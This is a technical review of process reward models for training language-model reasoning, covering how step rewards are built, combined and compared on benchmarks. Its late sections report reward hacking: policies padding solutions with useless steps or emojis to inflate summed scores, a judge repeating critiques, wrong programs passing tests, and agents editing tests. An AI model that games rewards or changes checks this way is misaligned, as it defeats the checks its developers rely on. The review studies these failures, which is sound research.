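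### Language models as step judges

A judge can check a step directly instead of inferring its quality from how often later steps succeed, and it can use the rest of the solution as evidence. *GPRM* (2026) has a model check whether each step is valid, whether it is still relevant to the problem, and whether later steps use it sensibly. The verdict on each step becomes part of the input for checking the next one. The method suits finished solutions better than search, because a search program would have to complete the solution from every candidate step before choosing one.

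Judges can miss subtle errors, so one approach is to run the judge several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter model to check advanced proofs, runs it eight times on each proof, and passes the proof only if all eight runs accept it. This method reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above a baseline that used GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

Requiring unanimity catches more errors but also rejects more good proofs. If eight runs err independently and each misses a given flaw 60% of the time, all eight will miss it only 1.7% of the time. But if each wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, at least one will do so 34% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real improvement in catching errors is smaller than calculated here.

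Shared blind spots also affect testing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that if a judge supplies the training reward, a final evaluation by a judge from the same family is circular.

### Step rewards from probabilities

Yuan and colleagues obtain step scores from answer labels alone, with no continuations and no judge. They train a language model π to act as an ORM, starting from a reference model π₀, and define its score for a whole solution y as

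> r(y) = β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Training adjusts π until right solutions score higher than wrong ones. DPO defines its reward in the same way. A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the steps, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so every step has its own share of the reward:

> reward of step t = β × log[π(step t | earlier text) / π₀(step t | earlier text)]

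To see what these shares measure, write q for their sum up to step t. The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is the ratio for the text so far, which equals exp(q/β), multiplied by the ratio for the rest. Now average over all the ways in which π₀ might continue. The average ratio for the rest is

> sum of π₀(rest) × π(rest)/π₀(rest) = sum of π(rest) = 1

Only the ratio for the text so far remains, which gives

> q = β × log[average of exp(r(y)/β) over π₀'s continuations]

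So q is a kind of value, and a step's reward, the change in q, is a kind of progress. The average gives extra weight to the best continuations, and β controls how much. A large β brings q close to the ordinary average, like a soft label, while a small β brings it close to the score of the best continuation, like a hard label. If a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one, the step that adds the numbers one at a time gets a reward of −0.47 with β = 1 and −0.055 with β = 0.05.

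The derivation holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, so it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The step rewards can only be as good as the whole-solution score they come from.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, this implicit PRM was better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than their own version of Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve it further. Much of the ability was already in the starting model. Across three policies, a single answer was correct 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing among up to 64 answers with an implicit PRM trained by DPO raised accuracy to 50.4%. Using the raw probabilities of Llama 3.1, which had received none of this training, raised it to 45.8%.

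Implicit PRMs have been much weaker at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two EurusPRM models on ProcessBench, and both had an F1 of about 31. PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, uses the same formula for its step rewards.

Probabilities can also measure progress towards a known answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate the probability the policy gives the reference answer after each step. A step earns a reward only if it raises the log-probability above its highest earlier level. If the log-probability goes from −4 to −3, −5 and −2, the three steps earn 1, 0 and 1. Without this rule, a policy could earn extra by making the answer less likely and then recovering. The method scores the reference answer once per step instead of generating several continuations, but it doesn't measure whether a step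 is true. In the earlier example, a policy that already gives 5,050 a high probability before the first step would earn little for any step, right or wrong.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also favours steps that move a model towards the right answer. On PRMBench, a test of step judgements, results were 21.87% better with its labels than with continuation labels.

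### Planning problems and formal checkers

For some problems, a program can work out exactly how good each step is. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used puzzles such as stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and moving parcels between cities. A planner that always finds a shortest solution gives each move one of five rewards:

| Kind of move | Reward |
| --- | --- |
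| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Leads to a position from which the best plan has to go back | 0.5 |
| Is legal but not on any best plan | 0.75 |
| Is on a best plan | 1 |

The scale combines correctness with progress. Adding the numbers one at a time, for example, would earn 0.75 because it is a valid but slow way to reach the goal. Running on ordinary processors, the planner produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems, and a program used templates to turn the steps into sentences.

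Pisano and Navigli added these planning steps to existing training data. For a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, the F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.0. For one trained on PRM800K, it rose from 60.6 to 62.9, and for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, it rose only from 73.5 to 73.6. Planning steps therefore seem to help more when the existing labels are poor. They helped the Qwen PRM more outside mathematics, where its average F1 on science, medicine and logic questions rose from 28.2 to 31.8.

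Formal checkers can label steps of logic or mathematics if somebody first translates them into a formal language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes recent work that trains step verifiers with such tools instead of human labels, and *VeriBound* (2026) bounds how well PRMs trained this way generalise to new examples. The checker tests only the formal version, so a translation error can make the label wrong. A valid step may also be useless, and a checker would accept all 99 additions in the example.

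Many steps cannot be fully translated into rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds its programs from ten basic operations, but rules alone carry out only four of them. The other six rely partly on a learned model, for example to decide which function a user's request calls for.

### Scores on ProcessBench

These results put the different kinds of label side by side, although the systems also differ in size and starting model:

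| System | Source of its step judgements | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EurusPRM, 7B | answer labels, through probabilities | 31 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7B | people | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompting | 61.9 |
| Gan and colleagues' model, 4B | people and answer labels | 65.8 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 7B | continuations and a judge | 73.5 |
| The same PRM after planning problems | as above, plus a planner | 73.6 |
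| Qwen team's PRM, 72B | continuations and a judge | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | prompting | 87.9 |

In April 2026, Pisano and Navigli still described the Qwen team's smaller PRM as the strongest of its size. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 with no special training for this task, had already beaten all the PRMs in the table. ProcessBench is therefore still useful for comparing small PRMs, but it is of little use for distinguishing today's much stronger models. Its solutions also come from open models from 2024, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

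### Progress as measured by another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should help the policy find right answers rather than measure whether each step is correct, since a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps along the way. They train "process advantage verifiers" to predict progress.

Their argument against value starts from beam search. In this procedure, a program keeps a limited number of partial solutions, has the policy write several next steps for each, and keeps the best of the results. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by value may keep the first and discard the second, because value gives the step credit for the position it started from. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank steps by

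> value under the policy + α × progress under a prover

The prover is the policy that writes the continuations for measuring progress, and α sets the weight of progress.

In reinforcement learning, using the policy itself as the prover adds nothing beyond what the reward for right answers already provides. In the earlier example, suppose the policy adds the numbers one at a time in a third of its attempts and pairs them up in the rest, and these steps have values of 0.25 and 1. The average value is 0.75, so the steps have progress of −0.5 and +0.25. They differ by 0.75 in both value and progress. Adding α times the progress to the reward therefore makes the gap 1 + α times as large, which is like raising the learning rate.

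The same holds in general. Progress is the value after a step minus the value before it, and the value before is the same for every possible next step. Subtracting the same amount from every option's reward doesn't change the average update, because the options' probabilities always sum to 1 and can't all rise or fall together. A good estimate of the policy's own progress can still make updates less noisy, which is the purpose of PPO's value function, but it doesn't change their average direction.

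A different prover can. The best choice is neither too strong nor too weak, because a very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a useless step, and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere. Setlur and colleagues built provers of different strengths by letting a policy make K attempts and keep a right answer if there was one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability v, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)ᴷ. Here is the progress it would assign to two harmful steps:

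| Attempts (K) | Step that lowers v from 0.75 to 0.25 | Step that lowers v from 0.05 to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| 32 | −0.0001 | −0.53 |
| 512 | 0 | −0.006 |

On the easy problem, extra attempts only make the damage harder to see. On the hard one, the damage is far easier to see with 32 attempts than with one, but becomes hard to see again with 512. Setlur and colleagues prove that the policy's guaranteed improvement grows with how strongly the prover distinguishes the policy's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts too much with the policy's own. A prover can therefore be useful even if it is weaker than the policy.

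They tested this on MATH with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than having an ORM choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Provers with four attempts worked best, compared with two or 32. When the models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter prover than as its own prover.

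Some of this gain comes from searching step by step, which the ORM baseline didn't use. When Setlur and colleagues used the combined score only to choose among complete solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, the gain over the ORM was about 4%. But beam search with the combined score was about eight times as efficient as beam search with value alone, so measuring progress also helped.

When Setlur and colleagues added progress rewards to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by more than 6% over training on outcome rewards alone, and the policy needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies they trained, although each policy soon outperformed it. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. They attribute this to exploration, since progress rewards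 still encourage the useful steps of a failed attempt, while outcome rewards discourage all of its steps equally.

All these tests counted right answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder. A policy trained this way could earn a positive reward for a false step that made its prover more likely to guess the answer.

### Combining step scores

To choose between finished solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores into one number. The usual rules are to multiply the scores, take the lowest or take the last, and they can rank solutions differently:

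| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps, all 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twenty steps, all 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps, the fifth 0.60 and the rest 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the step scores is right if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. The product also penalises long solutions, which is fair if every step really has a 5% chance of being wrong. But if the PRM never scores even a correct step above 0.95, the product unfairly penalises long, careful solutions. Using the minimum score avoids this, but gives a solution with one doubtful step the same score as one with ten equally doubtful steps.

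Each value already predicts the final result, so multiplying a solution's values or taking their minimum doesn't suit them. If the values are 0.75, 0.25 and 1, the product is 0.19 and the minimum is 0.25, even though the last value, which reflects all the earlier steps, predicts certain success. Adding up the progress of all the steps ranks solutions in the same order as their last values, because the sum is the last value minus the value of the bare question, which is the same for every solution.

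Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this. For PRMs trained on continuation labels, selecting solutions by the last step's score gave clearly better results than selecting by the product or minimum of the step scores. The product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score can also make a PRM behave much like an ORM. In four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so the PRM was often choosing solutions by their answers rather than their reasoning. The scoring rule also matters in reinforcement learning, where some methods use the minimum step reward instead of the usual sum.

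Step scores can also be combined with majority voting, by adding up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. Wang, Li and colleagues tried this with solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Adding voting raised accuracy on MATH from 47.0% to 48.1% but lowered it on GSM8K from 93.3% to 92.5%. They concluded that voting helps a weak reward model but can hurt a strong one.

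## Do step rewards improve training when answers can be checked?

In several published comparisons, adding step rewards to an answer check made small models a few percentage points more accurate. Nobody has published a comparable test on a large model, and the best-known large training run used no step rewards.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a simpler model, R1-Zero, that was trained before R1 itself. Its training started from a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Programs computed two equally weighted rewards, one for a right answer or code that passed prepared tests, and the other for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward assessed the content of the reasoning.

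R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With a majority vote over several attempts, it reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its solutions grew longer even though it was not rewarded for length, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped around step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

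The developers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. As a result, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Rewarding the text of the reasoning can therefore reduce performance, but this result is only weak evidence about rewards for correct steps, because the added reward measured language.

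The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave three objections to PRMs. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels can't be collected at scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline. The developers found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but not useful enough to justify the added computation and complexity in large-scale reinforcement learning.

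R1-Zero improved enormously without step rewards, but its developers published no matching run with a PRM, so we can't tell whether step rewards would have helped further. Their objections to PRMs are also mostly about computation and labels, problems that a better method might avoid.

### A PRM that learns alongside the policy

PRIME is an attempt at such a method. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) list obstacles much like DeepSeek's and try to avoid them by using the implicit PRM, which derives step scores from answer labels alone.

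In each round of training, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The method drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy. The PRM gives every token a reward, then trains on the same right-or-wrong labels, so it adapts as the policy changes. The policy trains on the sum of two advantages, one from the answer check and one from the token rewards. Nobody has to define or label steps, and the PRM needs no training beforehand because it starts as a copy of the policy.

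Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 examples and used eight GPUs. Their baseline, RLOO, is similar to GRPO and compares each solution's reward with the average for the other solutions to the same problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 28.8% over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, it averaged 36.9% with answer rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. The model trained with PRIME scored about 5 points higher than the one trained with answer rewards alone on MATH and OlympiadBench, but both scored 20.0% on AIME 2024.

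Each training step with PRIME took 28% longer, at 680 seconds instead of 531. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same reward from the answer check, so it got there in about half the time. It was still 3.7% ahead in a longer run of 800 steps, which suggests that its advantage is not limited to early training. The benefit depended on the training algorithm. After 240 steps, adding PRIME's rewards raised the average by 3.6 points with PPO but only 1.7 with GRPO.

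Updating the PRM during training was essential. Cui and colleagues also trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 solutions from other models and then froze it. It was accurate at first but became less so when the policy changed, as expected from DeepSeek's third objection. A PRM without this advance training, which learned from the policy's own solutions, became more accurate over time and produced a better policy. The PRM's size hardly mattered. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

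Cui and colleagues connect PRIME's speed to an older result about reward shaping. Suppose every partial solution has a score, and each step's reward is the change in that score. The rewards for a whole solution then add up to its final score minus its starting score, whatever steps it took. If all finished solutions have the same final score, these extra rewards can change how quickly training finds the best policy, but not which policy is best.

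PRIME doesn't fully meet that condition, because its token rewards add up to the PRM's score for the whole solution. If the PRM scores one correct solution higher than another, the policy gets more reward for it. If the PRM overrates a wrong solution, the extra reward offsets part of the reward lost by failing the answer check.

VinePPO estimates the value of reasoning steps from continuations during training, which is much slower than PRIME's approach. Cui and colleagues compared the two methods on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. After 96 training steps, their accuracy on MATH problems was nearly the same, 18.4% for VinePPO and 18.8% for PRIME, but VinePPO had taken 13.9 hours and PRIME 1.2.

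### Crediting the good part of a failed solution

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) think a PRM can locate the first error in a solution fairly well, but that its step scores are too unreliable to maximise. Their method in *Save the Good Prefix*, VPPO, rewards the steps before the first error in wrong solutions, and rewards correct solutions using only the answer check.

They examined 3,000 failed attempts and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first 34% of an attempt was correct. They also gave the model 32 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems. On eight problems, every attempt failed, but the model found the right answer when it restarted from the correct part of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had 32 new attempts from each failed solution it restarted, so it may have had up to 1,024 more chances at a problem.

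VPPO gives a reward of 1 to a right solution and 0.5 to the sound opening of a wrong one, then subtracts the average reward for the group, with each opening weighted by its share of the solution. Suppose the policy makes four attempts, and the first third of each failed one is sound:

| Right solutions out of four | Advantage of a right solution | Advantage of a sound opening | Advantage of the rest of a failed solution |
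| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

The policy can learn even when all four attempts fail. Once it solves half the attempts, it starts to receive penalties for sound openings too, though smaller ones than for errors. For a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues set these penalties to zero because its openings were usually worth keeping. They also withheld the reward from the last part of each sound opening, because otherwise the policy learned to split its work into more steps.

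They trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems and compared VPPO with GRPO on eight mathematics benchmarks. The PRM was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, and using it made each training step take about 10% longer. Average accuracy rose from 33.7% to 35.4% for the 4-billion-parameter base model, from 36.6% to 38.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model.

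The same experiments show that step rewards can easily make training worse. One rival method mixed the average PRM score with the answer reward and did worse than GRPO on all three models. Another gave each failed solution a reward based on how much of it was correct. It did worse than GRPO on both base models and beat it by only 0.2 points on the fine-tuned one. Both methods gave every token in a solution the same advantage, so they couldn't treat good steps differently from bad ones.

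Liu and colleagues also prove that rewarding a solution's correct opening steps can exponentially reduce the number of attempts needed. In their model of a hard problem, the policy works through a tree of H steps with few correct paths. Answer rewards require at least about 2ᴴ/H attempts, while VPPO's rewards require at most about H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, those bounds are about 52,000 and 20 attempts. VPPO's rewards depend on finding the first error, which real PRMs often fail to do.

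### Learning from expert solutions

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the PRM by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each training problem. The PRM learns to score these solutions higher than the policy's failed attempts, and the policy learns to raise its own scores. As the policy improves, the PRM has to find subtler differences between the policy's failed attempts and the expert solutions. The policy's correct solutions also count as expert ones, which made training more stable.

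Training still uses the answer check, which has a weight of 1, compared with 0.05 or 0.1 for the PRM. On eight GPUs, Wu and colleagues took 13.3 hours to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, compared with 9 hours for RLOO with answer rewards alone. The model's average accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.5% in mathematics and from 24.1% to 27.7% in programming. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose from 38.4% to 41.6% in mathematics and from 35.5% to 39.8% in programming.

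Some of these differences depend on very few problems. The smaller model solved three AIME 2024 problems with the PRM (10.0%) and one without it (3.3%). The two extra problems account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points gained in mathematics.

The RLOO baseline didn't have the expert solutions, so Wu and colleagues also tested a baseline that imitated them before training with RLOO. This second baseline did worse than RLOO alone, so the gain didn't come simply from having Claude's solutions.

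They also trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter policy on MATH with only the finished PRM as its reward, and it did about as well as one rewarded for correct answers. On problems the starting model couldn't solve, the PRM led to early progress, while answer rewards led to almost none. Cheng, Li and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well with a PRM alone (49.3%) and an answer check alone (48.3%), and better with both (53.3%).

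### Credit for tokens without judging steps

Some methods described as process rewards don't assess the reasoning. In *PRL*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) spread a single objective, the answer reward minus a KL penalty, over the steps of a solution. Their method needs no separate reward model or extra continuations, and they report higher average accuracy and a higher chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

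Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a later version of the work, describe the method as a correction to the KL penalty. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how far the rest of the solution moves from the reference policy. The corrected weight for token i is

> answer advantage − β × (sum of log[π / π₀] for token i and all later tokens)

where π is the policy's probability for a token and π₀ the reference policy's. Suppose a solution has three tokens whose log-ratios are 0, 0 and 2. The usual GRPO penalty affects only the third token. The corrected penalty is 2β for all three, because the first two led to the third.

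The correction has to be applied after GRPO calculates its advantages. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of solving the problem. The slope of this function is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, so GRPO multiplies the answer reward by a larger factor on hard problems. It would also multiply a penalty subtracted from the reward beforehand.

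In the main test, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, larger than those in the other comparisons, the correction gave a higher chance of at least one success in 16 attempts than the conventional penalties did. This isn't evidence that judging steps helps large models, because quality is still judged only by checking the answer. A false step gets the same credit as a true one if both lead to the same answer and the same divergence.

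### Do the gains hold at larger scale?

These are the main comparisons of learned step rewards with answer rewards alone. The averages cover different benchmarks, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Method and starting model | Answer check only | With step rewards | Extra time | Answer check kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRIME, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.9% | 41.0% | 28% per step | yes |
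| VPPO, Qwen3 4B base | 33.7% | 35.4% | about 10% per step | yes |
| VPPO, Qwen3 8B base | 36.6% | 38.0% | about 10% per step | yes |
| VPPO, Qwen3 4B fine-tuned | 42.9% | 44.8% | about 10% per step | yes |
| Inverse RL, Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 31.7% | 33.5% | 48% per run | yes |
| Inverse RL, Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 38.4% | 41.6% | not reported | yes |

Every method in the table keeps the answer check. One reason, according to *PRPO* (2026), is that low PRM scores for early tokens can push a policy towards cutting its answers short.

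The gains don't always appear in another group's experiments. When Wu and colleagues tested PRIME on their own models and data, it beat answer rewards in two of four comparisons. In mathematics, it was 1.8 points behind on the smaller model and 0.9 ahead on the larger. In programming, it was 1.1 points ahead on the smaller model and 4.4 behind on the larger. Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have tuned PRIME less carefully than its developers did. Even so, a benefit of a few points seems to depend on the setting.

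Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to a 32-billion-parameter model, which improved more than their 7-billion-parameter one, but they had no comparison run with answer rewards alone. When they skipped the fine-tuning stage, progress stalled after about 50 steps, possibly because the solutions had become less varied. DeepSeek had also skipped that stage for R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps.

PRIME's closest test to a modern reasoning model used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions. In 330 steps, PRIME raised the model's average score from 48.9% to 52.0%. It reached about the same training accuracy as DeepScaleR, an earlier project using answer rewards, in a third of the steps. But it scored 32.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.9% for DeepScaleR at the end of its first stage. The complete DeepScaleR run, which used over eight times as many GPU-hours, averaged 57.0%. PRIME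 saved time, but these results don't suggest that it would have ended up ahead.

The advantage of step rewards may shrink in large runs. With enough attempts, answer rewards gradually separate useful steps from useless ones, because useful steps appear more often in successful solutions. A long run also gives the policy more time to exploit a PRM's errors. And rewarding only the steps before the first error gives a strong reasoning model no credit for recovering from its mistakes.

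However, developers now train models on tasks that take hours, where each attempt is expensive and successes may be rare. Rewarding partial progress should help more on these tasks, provided there is a way to recognise it. Jia and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the question, because it compares how much data the best possible methods need, and developers use simpler methods. The evidence so far supports using step rewards to save training time on small models. It is still unclear whether they improve the final result of a large run.

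### Answer checks are proxies too

Cui and colleagues, like other researchers before them, call an exact match with a known answer an unhackable reward. An exact match is harder to exploit than a learned score, but it checks only the final answer. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with the right answer contained a faulty step.

In programming, the reliability of the check depends on the tests, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Cui and colleagues reward a program with the share of its tests that it passes, so one that fails a tenth of them still gets a reward of 0.9. This helps the policy learn from partial success, but a program that is wrong in rare cases may be useless to the person who needs it.

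Such errors matter most on hard problems. Suppose the tests accept every right program and mistakenly accept 2% of wrong ones:

| Share of the policy's programs that are right | Share of accepted programs that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The same tests that work well on easy problems could fail on problems the policy can rarely solve, because most of the programs that pass would be wrong. Training could then teach the policy to write wrong programs that pass the tests. A PRM might help by rejecting some of these programs, but only if it makes different mistakes from the tests.

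An agent that can run commands and edit files has more ways to satisfy a check without doing the task. It can even change the tests, as in the reports that Marklund and colleagues cite.

### When the reasoning is the answer

A proof has no final answer to match, and the statement to be proved is usually known to be true, so a proof has to be judged by its argument. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can supply the reward, but a person or a model has to judge a proof written in ordinary language.

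DeepSeek, which had rejected learned rewards for R1's reasoning problems, later built one for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model called the verifier lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek first trained the verifier to match scores from human experts.

Matching the scores was not enough, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low score while reporting faults that didn't exist, just as a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. The developers therefore also trained it to pass a second check, in which a model judges whether the reported faults are real.

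The verifier's score then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for wrongly reporting that the proof was sound. Training therefore encouraged it to find and fix mistakes before finishing. With a large amount of computation for each problem, the trained system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

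As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The developers ran the verifier many times on each new proof, checked the faults it reported, and used the confirmed results as labels. This is a form of the fresh labelling that reduces over-optimisation, but it involved people less and less. A fault that the verifier misses in every run never becomes a label, so the proof writer could learn to produce more such faults. The repeated checks in *AdvancedMathBench* have the same weakness.

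These graders give one score to the whole proof, so their scores aren't step rewards in the usual sense. But a single false step can invalidate the proof, and the grader has to find it. Rewarding the outcome is then largely the same as rewarding the reasoning, because the grader is judging whether the reasoning is sound.

DeepSeek has published its reward formulas, the weights of their parts and several failed attempts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have said they use reinforcement learning to train their models to reason, but they haven't published comparable details for their leading models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those models learned from step rewards, proof graders or answer checks alone. Answer checks look better in the public record partly because the developers who have described their methods in most detail chose them.

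## How do policies game step rewards?

A policy can game step rewards by adding steps that score well without helping to solve the problem, or by writing so little that the reward model detects no mistakes. Padding happens mostly when the step scores are added together, and other ways of combining them largely prevent it. Near-empty answers are harder to prevent because they contain no mathematical mistakes to penalize.

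A PRM gives a policy more errors to exploit than a model that scores only whole answers. If the PRM overrates 2% of steps at random, a ten-step solution has an 18% chance of containing an overrated step, and a fifty-step solution has a 64% chance. A policy in training can exceed these rates, because once it finds a kind of step that the PRM overrates, it can keep writing steps of that kind.

### Paying for extra steps

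In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on maths problems with PPO. Rewarding only right answers raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a PRM's score for every step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass over the training problems. Adding an ORM's score instead of the PRM's made no difference.

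The policy trained with the PRM wrote more and more short steps. One solution began with vague headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to steps that were just a single word or an emoji. It earned 146 points. The PRM gave the useless steps low scores, between 0.1 and 0.2, but these still added to the total. Forty steps scoring 0.13 each earned more than a right answer, which was worth 5 points.

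Simple corrections for length were unreliable. On artificially padded solutions, dividing the reward by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed penalty per step still rewarded some kinds of repetition more than the original solution. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the fall in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes over the problems and 12.4% after five.

Policies can also game process rewards outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes training a judge whose process reward depended on how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, the judge repeated identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

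### Sums and minimums

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the way reinforcement learning usually assigns credit. A step's return is its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, so a step gets credit for whatever follows it. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the fourth contains a mistake:

| Step | Score | Return from the sum | Return from the minimum |
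| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Although the solution fails, summing the step rewards reinforces its opening steps, the first most of all. Rewarding a sound opening can be useful, as it was in VPPO, but here the reward grows with every step the policy adds to the opening. In one of Cheng and colleagues' training examples, three lines of planning had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first wrong calculation had a return of −1.07, so a policy can get a higher return by planning and never calculating.

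Under PURE, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. No return can exceed the highest score the PRM gives, however many steps the policy writes. But sound steps before a mistake get the same return as the mistake, which loses some of the benefit step labels were supposed to provide.

PURE gets these returns by changing the rewards and leaving the rest of the training program alone:

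> new reward for step i = score i × exp(−score i / T) / [sum of exp(−score j / T) over all steps j]

The exponentials act as weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the lowest score. T controls how strongly the worst step dominates. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues use in their main experiments, the new rewards in the example are almost exactly 0, 0, 0, −1 and 0. Summing these in the usual way gives the minimum-based returns in the table. At T = 1, the new rewards are about 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, −0.61 and 0.07, so the mistake still outweighs the steps around it.

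Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared the PRM alone, an answer check alone, and a mixture in which the PRM scored every solution but the program checked answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best saved version from each run:

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM with 10% of answers checked |
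| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

All the PRM results in the table use the minimum. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25, even with some answers checked, and its average accuracy was about 30% by step 80. With the minimum, the PRM runs reached the same accuracy on MATH as the answer-check runs in about 30% as many training steps.

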